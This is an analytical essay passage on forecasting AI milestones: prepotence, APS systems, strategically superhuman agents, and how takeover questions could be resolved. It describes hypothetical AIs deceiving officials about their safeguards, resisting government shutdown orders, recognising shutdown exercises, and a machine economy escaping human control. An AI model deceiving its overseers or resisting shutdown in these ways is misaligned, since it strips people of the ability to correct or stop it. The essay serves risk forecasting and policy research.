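Prepotent AI is transformative by definition, so a prepotent deployment event cannot come before a transformative one. Under the definitions, AGI could arrive at any point in that sequence. A company might sell a human-level assistant for twenty years while people still ran the power stations it depended on and could switch it off at any time. A collection of specialised machines could also become prepotent before any single system counted as AGI, though AGI would probably come first because surviving human resistance takes a wide range of abilities.

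The choice of AGI definition could reverse that order. The machine economy is not a single unified software system, so it would never meet Metaculus's rules. The obedient state system might not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's rules, because its government would have little reason to sell it.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo imagines a government and a technology company pooling the country's computing centres to create an AI that is excellent at science and at predicting people, but poor at handling objects. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought. If a human expert costs $200 an hour, the Forecasting Research Institute's limit is $1,000, so this AI is ten times too expensive to count as AGI. Its clumsiness might also stop it from assembling the model car. It could still neutralise its opposition, for example by convincing officials that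 its safeguards work. It would not yet be prepotent, because a united humanity could switch it off at that stage, but nobody in power would want to.

Kokotajlo mainly objects to using economic growth to forecast when AI will become dangerous. He quotes Ajeya Cotra's description of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If growth rose from 3% a year to 30%, the economy would double in about 2.6 years instead of 23. But building factories and replacing workers takes time, while a political or military takeover could be much quicker. People might therefore pass the point of no return before growth picked up.

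This doesn't contradict the order of deployment events, because a prepotent AI could already be running while the economic statistics still looked normal.

As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies. This one is also closer to a decisive strategic advantage than to prepotence, because the conquerors were people, and a united humanity could have stopped the conquest. It still shows that a lasting transfer of power can come long before faster growth. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo stood by the argument and wrote that most of the risk comes from scenarios of this kind.

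### Milestones designed around danger

Joseph Carlsmith tried to describe the systems that could lead to a takeover without requiring AGI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines APS systems by three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
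- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain from power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. An APS system can consist of many smaller systems working together, and it need not be able to do every human job.

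Carlsmith deliberately defined APS systems broadly enough to include some that are not very threatening. He knew of no good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists. In 2021 he gave about a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build an APS system by 2070, but only about a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by then. The second estimate is lower because people would also have to deploy systems that sought power in unintended ways, and then fail to contain them. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%.

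*Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025) proposes the higher bar of "strategically superhuman" agents, which achieve more through real-world strategy than even the most capable groups of people. The relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, generals and statesmen, such as predicting people, building coalitions and adjusting plans over years. An AI that can't solve a Rubik's Cube by hand could still qualify, since it could pay somebody to do it.

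One reader objected that people with good AI tools would become better strategists, so the standard would keep rising and machines might never meet it, however powerful they became. The author accepted that the standard would change, but expected AI to copy most human improvements. Another reader pointed out that an agent on a laptop with little money would not defeat humanity. The author replied that this agent would not qualify, because the definition covers what an agent can achieve in its actual situation.

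That makes the concept more like prepotence, which also depends on the people and defences an AI faces. But a strategically superhuman agent only has to outdo the best human groups, so all of humanity might still stop it, particularly if people ran its power supply. This milestone and the APS milestone both require planning towards objectives, so an observer using them could overlook an economy of machines in which no human or machine was planning a takeover.

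### Why nobody could settle a bet on prepotence

A forecasting question needs someone who can later say what happened, and the four milestones differ greatly in this respect.

| Milestone | When someone could confirm it |
|---|---|
| AGI | When a system passes the chosen tests, possibly before its release |
| Transformative AI, on the rough definition | Once society or the economy has visibly changed, perhaps decades later |
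| Prepotent AI | Perhaps never with certainty |
| MPAI | When the last people are dying |

Suppose a share in a prediction market pays $1 if AI causes human extinction. Even if the chance of extinction is 20%, the share is worth nothing to a trader who wants to make money, because nobody would be left to collect. Its price would therefore be a poor measure of the risk. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* has a similar problem. The site's moderators are to choose among five futures in 2150, one of which is extinction "or similar". Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) closes at the end of 2049. According to the Manifold page, both dates are too late for profit-seeking bets.

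The judges a forecast depends on can also disappear for ordinary reasons. In September 2021, Metaculus asked *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, a question about a contest for programs that imitate human conversation. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

Prepotence would be hard to judge even if the judges survived, because it depends on what would happen if everyone agreed to stop the AI. If several governments tried to stop it and failed, a larger effort might still have worked. If nobody tried, there would be no direct evidence, and the AI could become prepotent without anyone noticing.

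*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that would settle such questions by its own judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asks its panelists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. Their answers are forecasts of the panel's opinion rather than of AGI itself. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, a critic pointed out that the Institute had reported forecasts of the panelists' opinions as if they were probabilities of rapid AI progress, and the Institute corrected its report.

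It is easier to ask about evidence people could see while they still had time to act. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for questions whose answers would change the minds of people worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating by itself and avoiding shutdown. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, who said real demonstrations would.

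### A question that people could settle

The following question goes further than a laboratory test, by asking about a deployed system. The thresholds and the council are invented.

Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, will a deployed AI system meet all three of these conditions during the same 90 days?

1. At least two national governments have ordered it to stop and taken action to stop it, and it is still running at the end of the 90 days.
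2. Machines provide its electricity, repairs and spare parts without human labour.
3. The equipment it controls uses at least one gigawatt on average, and at least twice as much as a year earlier.

The judge is a council of nine people. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Forecasting Research Institute each appoint three members. The council rules yes only if at least six members vote yes. If one of these organisations closes, the other two appoint its three members.

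**Evidence:** Government orders, incident investigations, equipment logs, records from electricity grids and satellite images, all published by 31 March 2032.

**Deadline for the verdict:** 30 June 2032. If fewer than six members can vote, the question is void.

The conditions represent the main parts of prepotence: resisting shutdown, not needing human workers, and growing towards an impact as large as humanity's. One gigawatt is about 1/19,000 of the world's energy use, so a system at the threshold would need about 14 more doublings to match it, which would take 14 years at one doubling a year. Even if the system were already prepotent, the council would probably still exist to declare it prepotent.

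The question is void if no council exists, because the event being forecast might have caused the council to disappear. Counting its absence as a "no" would then reward forecasters who had dismissed the danger.

The question can produce a false positive. Suppose a government runs the obedient state system in guarded data centres, with automated power stations and repair workshops. Two other countries order it to stop and impose sanctions, but its own government refuses to switch it off. Ninety days later it is still running, uses two gigawatts, and has doubled in size within a year. The council votes yes. On the unanimity reading that verdict is wrong, because the officials could stop the system with a single order, so it isn't prepotent. The vote still shows that real institutions failed to stop an AI, which is worth knowing.

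The council's vote can be a false negative. Suppose the machine economy uses 500 gigawatts by 2031, needs no human workers and could defend itself against everyone. People like its cheap goods, so no government orders it to stop. It therefore fails the first condition, and the council has to vote no even though the economy is prepotent. The council would also vote no on a spreading fleet that stayed on other people's computers, but that verdict would probably be correct, since people would still supply the fleet's power and spare parts.

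Removing the first condition would prevent this false negative, but the question would then count any large, fast-growing automated industry, even one with a working off switch. Letting inspectors order shutdown exercises on parts of the system might be better, although an AI might recognise them as exercises.

To use the forecast, people would have to allow for both errors. Suppose that forecasters give a 4% chance of a "yes", half of all "yes" verdicts would be correct, and 1% of "no" verdicts would miss a prepotent system. Leaving aside a void result, the chance of prepotence is then

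0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01 ≈ 3%.

Nearly a third of that risk comes from cases in which the council finds nothing.

### Choosing an event for each purpose

For economic planning, a definition that includes jobs and prices is the most useful. A finance ministry needs to know when machines could do most paid work at a cost employers would accept, because wages and tax revenue depend on it. Karnofsky's description about jobs and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI both address this, though the first is about most work and the second requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of transformative AI, adopts Karnofsky's rough definition but adds that the transition would take much less time than the earlier revolutions. This matters to planners because workers could retrain much more easily over fifty years than over five.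 Prepotence would be a poor event to forecast for this purpose, because AI could put millions of people out of work while remaining easy to switch off.

Safety policy needs a milestone that inspectors can check before a system is released. The APS definition is a reasonable starting point because it names abilities and covers systems that fall short of AGI. Its low bar would cause false alarms, so meeting it should lead to closer inspection and stronger safeguards rather than an automatic ban. Waiting for AGI would be riskier, since a developer could argue that a dangerous system did not qualify because it was too expensive or failed in one profession. Regulators would still need to monitor the machine economy separately.

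Prepotence is the right event to forecast for warning of irreversible loss, even though people can forecast it only through proxies. Growth statistics could improve for years after the last chance to stop a machine economy, and an AGI might never threaten human control. Since any one proxy can fail, forecasters should ask about each condition separately as well as about the combination. In the false negative above, the council would have to vote no on the combination, but separate forecasts could have shown years earlier that the machines would soon need no human workers, while governments could still stop them by withdrawing those workers.
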